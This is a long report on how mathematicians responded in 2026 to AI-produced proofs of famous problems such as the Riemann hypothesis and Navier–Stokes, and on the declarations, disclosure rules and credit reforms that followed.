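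The mathematicians who adopted formal, computer-checked proof were mainly those with proofs that nobody else could fully check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges. The referees gave up on verifying all the computer calculations, and the journal published the paper without their complete certification. Hales responded by starting a formal proof in 2003. It took about 12 years and half a million lines of code, and the final paper had 22 authors.

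Evidence also suggested that ordinary checking was less reliable than Thurston thought. Hanna and Larvor describe an experiment in which 109 mathematicians judged an elementary calculus proof, and 29 called it valid and 80 invalid. Some may have read it hastily or disagreed about how much detail a proof needs, but referees can do the same.

In late 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked for help with a theorem on which he had built a new theory. He feared that only he and his co-author had read the proof carefully. A team led by Johan Commelin used Lean, a newer proof assistant, to formalise the hardest part within six months. Buzzard, who took part, reports that the work helped Scholze understand what made the proof work and led Commelin to simplify the argument.

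That success complicates Thurston's contrast between formal proofs and human understanding, but people wrote that proof. Buzzard also describes a formal proof that a program had translated into Lean from another system. It consisted of tens of thousands of unreadable lines, and a person could learn from it only that the theorem was true.

Kontorovich wanted formal proofs for a different reason, as protection against AI's mistakes. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and an argument has 1,000 steps, then:

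chance of a correct proof = 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never catches its own. Kontorovich's second argument does not depend on the calculation. If an AI system wrote 100 papers a day and only one contained an error, he would not rely on the system, because he would have to check all 100 to find the bad one. He would rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs. Kontorovich advises the organisation that develops Lean, but he acknowledged that in September 2025 he could not even state most of the theorems he cared about in Lean, because its library lacked the necessary definitions.

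### Expectations up to the end of 2025

Mathematicians had some reason to distrust predictions about AI. In the late 1950s the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true about three decades late.

By 2021 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy expected machines to beat people at finding and proving new theorems by 2030, according to *Machine-Learning Mathematical Structures* (2021). Buzzard, who was unusually enthusiastic about proof assistants, disagreed, writing that December that computers would not put mathematicians out of a job. He promised to eat his hat if, within ten years, a computer working alone proved the Riemann hypothesis or any other open problem of interest to mainstream pure mathematicians. Less than five years later, an OpenAI model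 disproved a well-known Erdős conjecture about distances between points, as Moradifam recounts in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026).

Early language models did little to change sceptics' minds. Andrew Granville wrote in *Accepted proofs* (2023) that tools like ChatGPT were not the same as intuition and that there were not yet any "thinking machines". Two years later he told Quanta Magazine that the models' progress was stunning and had gone far beyond the limits he had expected. He added that most mathematicians had their heads "buried firmly in the sand".

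More mathematicians paid attention after July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the result shocked mathematicians, and that some who had dismissed the models as too error-prone began experimenting with them. But Olympiad problems have known answers, so it was still reasonable to doubt that the models could do research.

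The mathematicians Quanta Magazine interviewed in spring 2025 disagreed about how much work would remain for people. Adam Topaz thought they would move to a higher level of abstraction, much as Ellenberg had argued. Emily Riehl found it hard to imagine anyone but humans guiding the subject. Mark Kisin expected that in 10 to 100 years mathematicians might resemble literary critics, analysing and teaching proofs that machines had written. These mathematicians had thought about AI more than most, so we can infer little from their answers about what Granville's less attentive colleagues expected.

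Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto came closest to expecting that machines would overtake him. Working with AI had persuaded him that much of his research was combining known facts in standard ways, which a machine could do. He said it would hurt his ego if a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, but he would happily learn the proof if the model could explain it.

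## Mathematicians' reactions to AI proofs of famous problems in 2026

### Two counterexamples and a congress

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called it arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI. The result was impressive but did not threaten most mathematicians' work. Weinreich (2026), whose essay *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* opposes all use of AI in the field, still calls such counterexamples remarkable and grants that they left people the hard work of writing and explaining new ideas.

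On 19 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that the company's model Claude Fable had found. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns polynomial maps, which are formulas that send each point of a space to another point. A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches the space around each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere and not zero, another polynomial map can always reverse the first one. Fable's map has a determinant of −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same place:

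F(a) = F(b) = F(c)

This map has no inverse, because it sends all three points to the same output. The counterexample settles the question in three or more dimensions.

Anyone with the formula could check the counterexample, and others had done so by the time Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next morning. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "a great time to be alive". Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, was more worried, especially for junior mathematicians. He could see that the counterexample was correct but wanted "to be able to tell a story" about it.

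Buzzard still thought models couldn't write a delicate 150-page proof, because they covered gaps with plausible filler. Weinreich was more alarmed by an experiment reported that month. Ronnie Cheng had finished but not yet released a paper in matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics. An AI system called Danus solved the same problem without access to the paper and wrote an equivalent proof.

That evidence came from one paper, whose author chose the test. The First Proof project ran a broader trial with ten research problems whose solutions had never been online. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that, for seven of them, experts judged that at least one of four AI systems had produced an acceptable solution. Weinreich objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google funded the project, including research grants for the referees. That funding is a good reason to be cautious about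 the grading, but the models could not have copied the answers.

The International Congress of Mathematicians, held every four years, opened in Philadelphia in late July. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. The next day, Terence Tao said in a public lecture that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Howlett (2026), in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, sensed that anxiety was reaching a critical point at the congress. Understanding AI's reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians there and was surprised by how many were optimistic about their own work. The two impressions are compatible, since a mathematician can look forward to next year's research and still fear for the profession.

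### Disputed credit and hundreds of proofs at once

In September the mood became angrier. On the 7th, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a result that he and Alpöge had found about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. He also accused OpenAI of serious misconduct (Guillen, 2026, *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*). The next day OpenAI announced that its model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for fluids with friction can break down when an external force acts on the fluid. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a one-million-dollar prize. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a proof that the equations can break down even without an external force.

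Mathematicians were now reacting to the companies' conduct as well as to the mathematics, and within days thousands had endorsed a protest by Fields medallists. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt acknowledged the anger but argued that the basic problem was the technology and would remain however well the companies behaved.

On 5 October Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, described the community's response to AI as generally positive and encouraging. The next day, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, give percentages that imply roughly these numbers:

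| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| Posed to the model | About 4,000 |
| Included in the release | 372 |
| Fully solved | About 234 |
| Solved in special cases | About 100 |
| Accompanied by a complete Lean proof | About 156 |
| Withdrawn within four days | 3 |

The model therefore fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it tried. But each result took only about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost 100 to 1,000 dollars.

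One of the results was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Both this and the full Riemann hypothesis concern a standard formula that estimates how many prime numbers there are up to x. Roughly speaking, they limit how wrong the formula can be:

error ≤ about x^θ

The full hypothesis is that θ can be as low as ½, while the weaker version requires only some θ below 1. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of signed comments, Tim Santens said he had thought of even the weaker version as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer said in the same collection that the AI's solutions to two unrelated problems both used Sauer's favourite trick, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another. Sauer was "stunned" and called the solutions deeply creative.

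Alex Kontorovich said a person who had done this would receive an instant Fields Medal. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) describes mathematicians as split between excitement and alarm. Both articles appeared within four days of the release, so they record first reactions from people willing to comment.

### The Riemann hypothesis

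On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note and no readable paper. By the next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, had checked the proof and declared "full confidence" in it.

In his note, Alpöge put the length of a written version at over 250,000 pages. He later said that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Nobody had read the proof. Reading the Lean code at ten seconds a line would take a person working 2,000 hours a year almost 24 years.

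After earlier announcements of this kind, mathematicians took months to find out whether the theorem was true. This time they knew within a day, but they lacked an explanation. Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026). The Association for Human Mathematics, a protest group, wrote in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that AI had turned mathematicians' world upside down within months.

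### Will people keep supplying the ideas?

Yu Deng, another of the 2026 Fields medallists, expects people to devise theories and frameworks and AI to fill in technical details. He told Understanding AI that as AI improves, "we'll redefine what are technical details", and that the joy of mathematics will remain. This is close to Ellenberg's earlier argument that mathematicians reclassify whatever a computer can do as computation.

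Tsimerman replies that people keep changing their claims about what machines will never do. They said that a program that could talk would never do mathematics, and later that one that could win contests would never do research. Events since July favour him. Four months after Buzzard judged a 150-page proof to be beyond the models, Claude and Alpöge had produced a far longer one. Litt adds the practical objection that universities change slowly, so if they start rewarding the skills that models lack today, the models may have acquired them before the new rules take effect.

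Deng can point out that the Riemann proof still needed a mathematician to steer it, though Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge also thinks a proof this difficult suggests that mathematicians lack the right concepts. If so, there is plenty of theory left to build, but people may not be the ones who build it.

Tsimerman predicts that AI will very soon be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians currently do. He was about to join a company that profits from such expectations, but he was also using the publicity to draw people into AI safety, and he had already stopped taking graduate students because he couldn't promise them a research career.

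The best reply to him comes from Tao's October talk. In the slides, *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) calls AI's abilities extremely jagged. They are astounding where a computer can check the answer and good data are plentiful, but inadequate where success is subjective or depends on the real world. Most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after massive spending on computing. The 6 per cent success rate in October fits that description.

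To show an advantage over AI, people would have to solve famous problems that AI cannot, so the existence of unsolved problems is not enough. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list and Claude to count solutions to well-known problems. The count was about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none involving language models, and 13 in 2026, all involving them. Pagel's count is informal and includes a candidate theory of quantum gravity.

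### Credit for digesting proofs

In his congress lecture, Tao began by assuming that AI will become good at research, and asked what mathematicians should then want. "Solve as many problems as possible" used to be a reasonable goal, because working on a hard problem also produced new techniques, trained students and brought people together. The number of problems solved could therefore serve as a measure of these other benefits. But a measure stops working once people aim only at it, and AI companies have strong reasons to aim at famous problems.

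Tao instead describes problem-solving as a series of stages:

open problem → proof → checked proof → clear explanation → acceptance by other mathematicians → standard theory

In the last stage, mathematicians replace the first proof with the right one, connect the result to related work and put it in textbooks. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable. He expects AI to speed up the early stages most, so that proofs arrive faster than mathematicians can take them through the later ones. His forecast in the lecture was conditional, but by October he described an age of "proof abundance" as already beginning.

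His remedy is to give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs, which includes explaining, refereeing and publishing them. He also proposes that mathematicians should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. A proof that no one can explain would count as incomplete even if a computer had verified it.

Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT reach a similar conclusion, according to McBurnett. They compare credit for theorems to gold coins in a city where strangers arrive with a philosopher's stone. Once anyone can make gold, it stops working as money. Etingof has consulted for Anthropic since July, though he says he held these views before then.

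Weinreich objects that checking a flood of AI papers sounds boring, not prestigious, and that machines could take over refereeing too. He adds that explaining a whole paper to a sceptical audience can take a full graduate course. At that rate, the problems OpenAI fully solved in October would fill about 234 courses. Tao could answer that most of those results don't need such treatment, and that deciding which ones do would be part of the work. But a change of values among mathematicians wouldn't be enough, because they would still have to persuade universities to hire and promote people for this work.

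### Litt's library of all proofs

Litt imagines a library that contains a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides who can find and explain any proof. He thinks a mathematician who walked in would be thrilled and immediately start asking questions, first about famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis and then about a personal obsession. The mathematician would keep working until they understood the answers.

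This argument doesn't depend on any weakness in AI, since the library's guides already explain things well. In September Litt made the more general argument that a machine superhuman at every part of mathematics might produce answers that people value, but "would not, in itself, produce human understanding of those answers".

It is unclear who would pay the visitors and whether enough of them would come. When William Thurston solved the main problems about foliations, many people left the field even though interesting questions remained. Timothy Gowers, quoted in Understanding AI, worries that the literature could grow vastly without any community of experts who share an understanding of it.

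Litt takes this danger seriously. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026), the published version of a talk he gave at a workshop hosted by OpenAI in August, describes a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics but progress stalls. Universities keep rewarding papers, so the best career strategy is to have a model pick conjectures and settle them, producing several short papers a day. Hardly anyone reads the papers, including their listed authors.

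He called this a story, not a prediction, but several parts of it had already begun. Three groups had proved Feige's 1/e conjecture almost simultaneously with very similar arguments, and at least two had used AI. Researchers were posting fewer questions and answers on MathOverflow, a site where they help each other. Several colleagues had told Litt that they no longer wanted to discuss unfinished work, because a model might be able to reconstruct a paper from a few key ideas. If this reluctance spreads, mathematicians will lose some of the conversations Litt hopes will survive.

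### Whether a proof must be understood

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two senses of proof: a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, and an argument that people can grasp, share and build on. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct an enormous logical proof without first having some idea of why the theorem was true. AI can now produce the first without the second. De Toffoli and Duede accept that a Lean proof makes a result certain, but they think a genuine proof must also be intelligible, so on their view OpenAI has given an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not yet a solution.

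De Toffoli and Duede made a related argument in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, after the Riemann announcement. A traditional proof lets people check a theorem for themselves. Nobody can do that with 17 million lines, so mathematicians have to trust the software.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks objections of this kind "will not age well". His essay in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) was a reply to the Fields medallists, but it also applies to De Toffoli and Duede. Standards of proof have changed before, from geometric constructions to symbolic algebra and then to computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb, and mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. Nguyen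 compares the change to satellite navigation, which turned finding one's longitude from a great scientific problem into something that needs no skill.

Nguyen is right that no single person needs to understand a whole proof. But different people had understood and written the parts of the proof classifying finite simple groups, while nobody had read large parts of the Riemann proof when it appeared. The comparison with navigation is weaker. Sailors wanted to know their position, and satellites provide it. Nguyen concedes that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, which a certificate of correctness does not provide.

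De Toffoli and Duede's argument is limited to what deserves to be called a proof, and doesn't address whether the theorem is true. The Riemann hypothesis is now a theorem, so the many results that assumed it now hold unconditionally. The objection will also stop applying to any proof once a person or a machine makes it intelligible.

### The case for refusing AI altogether

Weinreich thinks mathematicians should not use AI at all. On this view, a paper matters mainly because it certifies that a person has worked through a piece of mathematics and fully understood it, and a machine-written paper does not certify this about the person who submits it. Weinreich also considers writing essential to that understanding, since people know best what they have written up themselves.

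Weinreich also fears for mathematicians' jobs, since it is hard to argue that the public should pay someone to prompt a computer. And if an AI disaster turned people against the AI companies, mathematicians who had worked with them would share the blame.

These arguments led to proposals that departments reserve some posts for mathematicians who don't use AI and give more weight to AI-free papers in promotions. Another proposal was for journals to replace authorship with co-ownership, so that anyone who showed the understanding expected of an author could claim a share in a result, even years after publication.

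Litt replies that mathematicians need a plan that doesn't depend on AI's abilities disappearing. Their refusal would not have prevented the Riemann proof, which came from an employee of an AI company. Weinreich calls this sort of reasoning determinism and says mathematicians can still influence which future they get. They can probably influence their own hiring and teaching, much as FIDE keeps engines out of its tournaments without affecting what engines can do.

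But chess arbiters watch players in one hall for a few hours, whereas mathematicians write papers over months and mostly in private, so an AI-free post would rely on trust. Co-ownership is a stronger proposal because people would have to show their understanding in front of others, whatever tools they had used beforehand. It closely resembles Tao's rule about expert-level talks, and mathematicians could adopt both co-ownership and Tao's rule without agreeing on whether to use AI.

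### Will explaining stay human?

Tao's plan and much of the hope at the congress rest on the idea that people will still explain and understand mathematics after machines take over the proving. Weinreich's best evidence against this idea comes from Tao's blog, where Tao posted a "digestion" of Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an attempt to show where the counterexample came from. According to Weinreich, Tao disclosed there that he was largely reporting ideas that AI had generated while he was writing the post.

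Weinreich compares this to an old chess trick in which a novice plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of either a win or two draws, but has only relayed the grandmasters' moves.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Tao chose the questions and could judge the answers, which the novice cannot do. He is more like the human on a human–engine chess team, though those humans eventually stopped making their teams measurably stronger.

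In an essay that Proofs and Prompts published beside Nguyen's, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems but remain bad at understanding them. In August Tao still thought AI's record on exposition was mixed, because it dwelt on trivial steps, hurried past the new ideas and often failed to relate a result to earlier work. He expected this to improve but worried that too much polish could remove useful signs of difficulty. When people write up a proof, they tend to leave traces of what they found hard, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which help readers see where to slow down.

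There is some evidence that AI-written proofs reuse results less than people's do. Mathematicians reuse results to shorten proofs. A 100-line argument needed ten times takes 1,000 lines if repeated, or about 110 if proved once as a lemma and cited. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how much of this possible shortening formal proofs achieve. AI-written proofs achieved 31 per cent, and those in Mathlib 73 per cent. Among proofs that call no automation, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent.

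Mathlib is a demanding standard because volunteers have revised it for years, so part of the gap may come from comparing first drafts with finished work. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had models prove propositions from Euclid's *Elements* and compared which earlier results each proof cited. The AI proofs resembled each other almost twice as much as they resembled the human ones. This is evidence of a distinct style, but ancient geometry is very different from work on the Riemann hypothesis, and an unfamiliar style can still be readable.

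In April, David Bessis predicted in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that formal mathematics would split into two layers. He called the upper layer Mathlib and the lower one "Mathslop", a store of results known to be true through proofs that no person had ever understood. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that this would be temporary, because superhuman AI could easily rewrite the proofs for people, within the limits of human understanding.

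The Riemann proof soon provided a test. McBurnett lists what appeared in the ten days after the announcement:

- A team at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines and added a reading guide. At ten seconds a line, that is about five months' reading instead of almost 24 years.
- Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page exposition that Claude, Codex and Gemini had written under his direction, followed by a 45-page outline of the shorter version.
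- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a 73-page account, which lists the steps it still takes on trust.
- About ninety people and their AI agents checked a rival 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. They found 293 false statements and a crucial step that was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

Machines were therefore doing much of the explaining and checking within days of producing the proofs. This supports the LessWrong commenter's view and undermines any plan that relies on people remaining the better explainers. The mathematicians still chose and directed the projects. Nobody had yet had time to measure how much readers learned, or to test whether Rubinstein and Adriazola could give the expert-level talk that Tao asks for.

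A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give some number theorists an AI-written account of the proof and others an account that a specialist wrote without AI, then ask both groups to solve a new problem that requires the main idea. If the group with the AI-written account did as well, mathematicians would have little reason to treat exposition as work that is safe from AI.

Understanding is different, because nobody can understand something for someone else. In that sense Litt is right that understanding will stay human however good AI becomes. But the same is true of enjoying music, and few people are paid to do it. Litt's argument gives mathematicians a reason to keep doing mathematics, but they will need a different one for why anyone should employ them.

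### Grief and enthusiasm

In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) recalls feeling shivers on reading Alpöge's announcement. Every living mathematician had grown up with the hypothesis unproved. Yates compares the change to waking up to find that a mountain always visible from the bedroom window has vanished, and that the other landmarks might go too. Yates also compares the proof to AlphaGo's move 37.

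Pagel called her essay "an existential crisis of a post" and asked what it now means to be a human mathematician. She wrote that she was excited about the new links between branches of mathematics that must be hidden somewhere in the proof, but distressed, partly because nobody knew where. Yates works on mathematical biology and Pagel on healthcare, so neither lost a research problem that November. Someone who had spent 20 years on the Riemann hypothesis might have felt much worse, or been relieved to see it settled.

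Tao also spoke of loss in an October interview that McBurnett quotes. He said there had been "something romantic" about the heroic age of mathematics, when Andrew Wiles could work alone in an attic for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem. He expects that age to give way to an industrial era of much larger projects, with exciting possibilities. In Petriglieri's terms, he was describing a threat to the enactment of an identity, because a mathematician may keep the title and salary but lose the chance to work like Wiles.

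Other mathematicians enjoyed using AI. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, pays $200 a month for an AI system that searches the literature, fills gaps in his proofs and reviews his drafts. It directs him to the results he needs, whereas before he would face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help. He told Understanding AI that he feels "more focused, more motivated" when he reads those results. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez was impressed when ChatGPT built an example that would have been very hard to find even with a computer program.

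Both spoke before the Navier–Stokes announcement, and both were using AI on their own projects. Neckrasov said he wanted it to help him process his ideas faster, "rather than replace my own ideas".

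## Declarations, publishing rules and credit in mathematics

Mathematicians have no equivalent of FIDE, which can search and ban players. The International Mathematical Union (IMU) awards the Fields Medal and speaks for the profession, but it can't control what people publish or whom universities hire. Mathematicians who wanted common rules for AI therefore began with statements of principle and hoped that journals, departments and funders would act on them.

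### The Leiden Declaration

The first of these statements grew out of a workshop at the Lorentz Center in Leiden in September 2025, before the AI proofs of 2026. About 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists attended. Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, report that some participants wanted computers to free them from writing out proofs, while others thought this work might be essential to the craft.

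Commelin and his fellow organisers proposed a non-binding "living statement of ethical principles". They compared it with the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. Those precautions gained force in 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the laboratories it funded.

A working group of 16 published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) on 2 June 2026, after eight months of work on the text. The declaration lists five values and a threat to each.

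| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give certainty and explain why a result is true | AI produces plausible but unreliable arguments, which overload reviewers |
| Named authors take credit and responsibility | Models return results without citing the work they draw on |
| Anyone can check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Employers and funders reward AI use for its own sake, which harms people without access and people who refuse to use it |
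| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts before experts can assess them |
| Mathematicians build understanding and choose their own questions | Companies draw research towards problems that suit automation |

The pairings fit well except for the third, because a rule that everyone must be able to check a proof would not stop departments from favouring people who use AI. The first threat also covers formal proofs, since a computer can verify every step of a proof even when its formal statement doesn't match what the author meant.

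The Declaration's most specific recommendations are for individuals. It asks authors to include a section on the tools they used, take full responsibility for correctness and citations, and never credit an AI system as an author. It also asks them to look for the sources of any idea a model gives them, and to say in the paper if they can't find them. Professional organisations are asked to write policies for publishing and reviewing, insist on peer review, and support research laboratories that are independent of industry. The Declaration asks governments to regulate AI companies and pay for public computing, and asks companies to meet the standards that mathematicians expect of each other.

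The IMU endorsed the Declaration, and 2,616 people had signed it by 19 June. The London Mathematical Society's news item *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), posted the day the Declaration was published, summarises the text and links to the society's own AI policy, but doesn't announce an endorsement.

David Bachman, a mathematics professor, thought the recommendations did more to preserve the culture of mathematics than its values. As Bachman (2026) points out in *The Leiden Declaration*, mathematicians normally cite only the results they use directly. As AI produces more of those results, citations of the human work behind them will decline, even if every model cites its sources perfectly. He also asked what mathematicians should do if the shortest proof of the Riemann hypothesis were 10 billion lines long. Five months later they had one of 17 million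 lines, and the Declaration gave little guidance on how to treat it.

### The Fields medallists' statement

By September, mathematicians were also worried about correct proofs. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major open problems in many fields, but objected that companies were using these problems as a benchmark, to the detriment of mathematics.

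The medallists argue, much as Tao had in his congress lecture, that solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then worked into textbooks. They say that companies rushing out one answer after another leave no time for this, or for crediting earlier work. They fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas.

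The Leiden Declaration is a set of recommendations, most of them for mathematicians and their institutions. The medallists' statement is a public warning, mainly to AI companies, and contains no specific rules. The Declaration raises the issues of warfare, surveillance and environmental damage, while the medallists present mathematics as an early example of what could happen to other intellectual work.

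They also wrote it much faster. Tao, one of the 25, said it came out of a week of discussions and regretted that there had been no time for the kind of consultation behind the Declaration. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier, but now thought the situation had become much worse.

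More than 7,200 people had signed in the five days to 16 September, almost three times as many as the Declaration had attracted in 17 days. Famous signatories and anger at OpenAI probably both contributed. Neither total shows how many mathematicians read the text and decided not to sign.

### Objections from Doğan and Gowers

In his essay for Proofs and Prompts, M. Levent Doğan found it naive to complain that corporations have different goals from mathematicians, since nobody had reason to expect otherwise. He agreed that mathematics is about understanding, but said its institutions have long rewarded output. Hiring committees judge postdocs by their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. He thought it strange to build such a system and then "blame machines for becoming extraordinarily efficient" at producing what it rewards. In his view, the medallists had wasted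 a chance to push for different rewards.

The statement says that the profession will have to adapt, but not how. Tao's proposal to give more credit for digesting proofs would answer Doğan's objection if universities adopted it.

Timothy Gowers had a different reason for not signing. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he agrees that mathematics faces a crisis and that people learn a great deal from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and he later understood sequences of differences better because he had discovered them for himself. But he rejects the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians, including Gowers, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. He didn't want to tell them their temperament was wrong, and he feared the community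 might become bitterly divided.

Gowers suspected that most signatories cared more about the understanding mathematicians share than about their individual motives. If so, his views are closer to the medallists' than his refusal to sign suggests. Someone who works purely for the pleasure of solving problems still relies on colleagues to explain and simplify earlier results. Gowers disclosed that OpenAI had given him free and early access to models but had never paid him.

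### Pledges and disclosure

Some mathematicians made personal commitments. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), which announced its founding the day after the medallists' statement, asks members to promise publicly not to work for AI companies or publish AI-generated text. Members can also pledge not to use AI in core mathematical activities. The association has working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies.

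Three German mathematicians, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), took the opposite view that week in *AI and Mathematical Research*. They argue that blanket bans would not stop people from using AI and might lead them to hide it. They want collective rules that can change with experience and default protection for unpublished research.

Journals have mostly responded by asking authors to disclose their use of AI. In January 2023 arXiv, the server where most mathematicians post papers before publication, told authors to report significant use of text-generating AI in line with the standards of their field, and not to list a program as an author. By June 2026 the American Mathematical Society and the IMU's publishing committee had also produced material on AI. Springer, one of the largest mathematics publishers, has told at least one journal's editorial board that it will require AI statements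 with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) is the source of that news and also provides a rare measurement of what authors disclose. Hendrik De Bie, a professor at Ghent, read all 152 papers that appeared on arXiv in classical analysis and representation theory from 14 to 18 September.

| What the paper said about AI | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
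| Nothing | 85 | 55.9% |
| The authors did not use it | 6 | 3.9% |
| They used it only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| They used it for the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |

So many authors said nothing that the true level of use could be almost anything above a third. If every statement was truthful, the share of papers that used AI for mathematics lies between these limits:

53 / 152 ≈ 35% and (53 + 85) / 152 ≈ 91%

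De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors, asking those who had made no statement about AI to add one, even if they had not used it. He received 33 replies. Several authors promised to add a statement, but some people refused to name the model they had used. An arXiv editor promised to look further into the matter.

A vague statement about AI use helps readers very little. De Bie wants authors to say which model they used, for which theorem or section, and whether they used it to explore, prove or review, and to declare any money or privileged access they received from AI companies. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, goes further in *On AI Disclosures* (2026). He calls on journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure mandatory as a matter of urgency, and on authors to treat it as part of the research instead of a chore.

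Manuel Rivera, an associate professor at Purdue University, requires his PhD students to tell him whether and how they use AI (Rivera 2026, *Statement on AI usage for PhD students*). He worries that they could lose the mathematical maturity that comes from confusion and dead ends.

### Credit, authorship and hiring

Doğan's complaint about rewards soon gained influential support. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications on 22 and 23 October. The center's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) acknowledges that theorem production has been the main measure of achievement for decades, shaping hiring and promotion, and recommends a broader measure.

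Under its proposals, departments would give credit for clear exposition, good questions, formalisation and the upkeep of shared resources. Turning an important AI proof into readable mathematics would count as a contribution in its own right. Being first to prove a result would matter less, especially when someone could get the proof from an AI tool with little work. But a person who proves a result independently, or makes real progress towards it, would still get credit if an AI system produced an overlapping proof.

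This last proposal would protect people like Ronnie Cheng, who had proved a theorem but not released it when an AI system proved it too. A committee would have to believe that the person's work was independent, which is easier if there are dated drafts or colleagues who heard about it early. Mathematicians who keep unfinished work to themselves for fear of AI will find their independence harder to show.

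Job applicants might also submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate mathematics. Departments might accept research statements with no future plans, a concession to uncertainty, since these statements normally set out several years of work. For large projects, papers could list who did the analysis, checking and writing, as papers in laboratory sciences do. Where authors don't divide the roles clearly, they should collectively understand the paper in detail, even if a computer has checked it.

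Harvard CMSA also disagrees with the Association for Human Mathematics about industry. It wants universities to offer flexible leave and joint appointments so that people can move to and from companies more easily, while the association's members promise not to work for AI companies. But both want to keep a place for mathematicians who don't use AI.

The summit could only recommend these changes. Departments can adopt some of them in the next hiring season, but a committee with hundreds of applications can count papers far more quickly than it can judge exposition. The summit's organisers expect many of the changes to increase professors' workloads for a time. AI can also help produce videos and written explanations, so committees would learn more from a live talk followed by questions.

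### Release rules for AI companies

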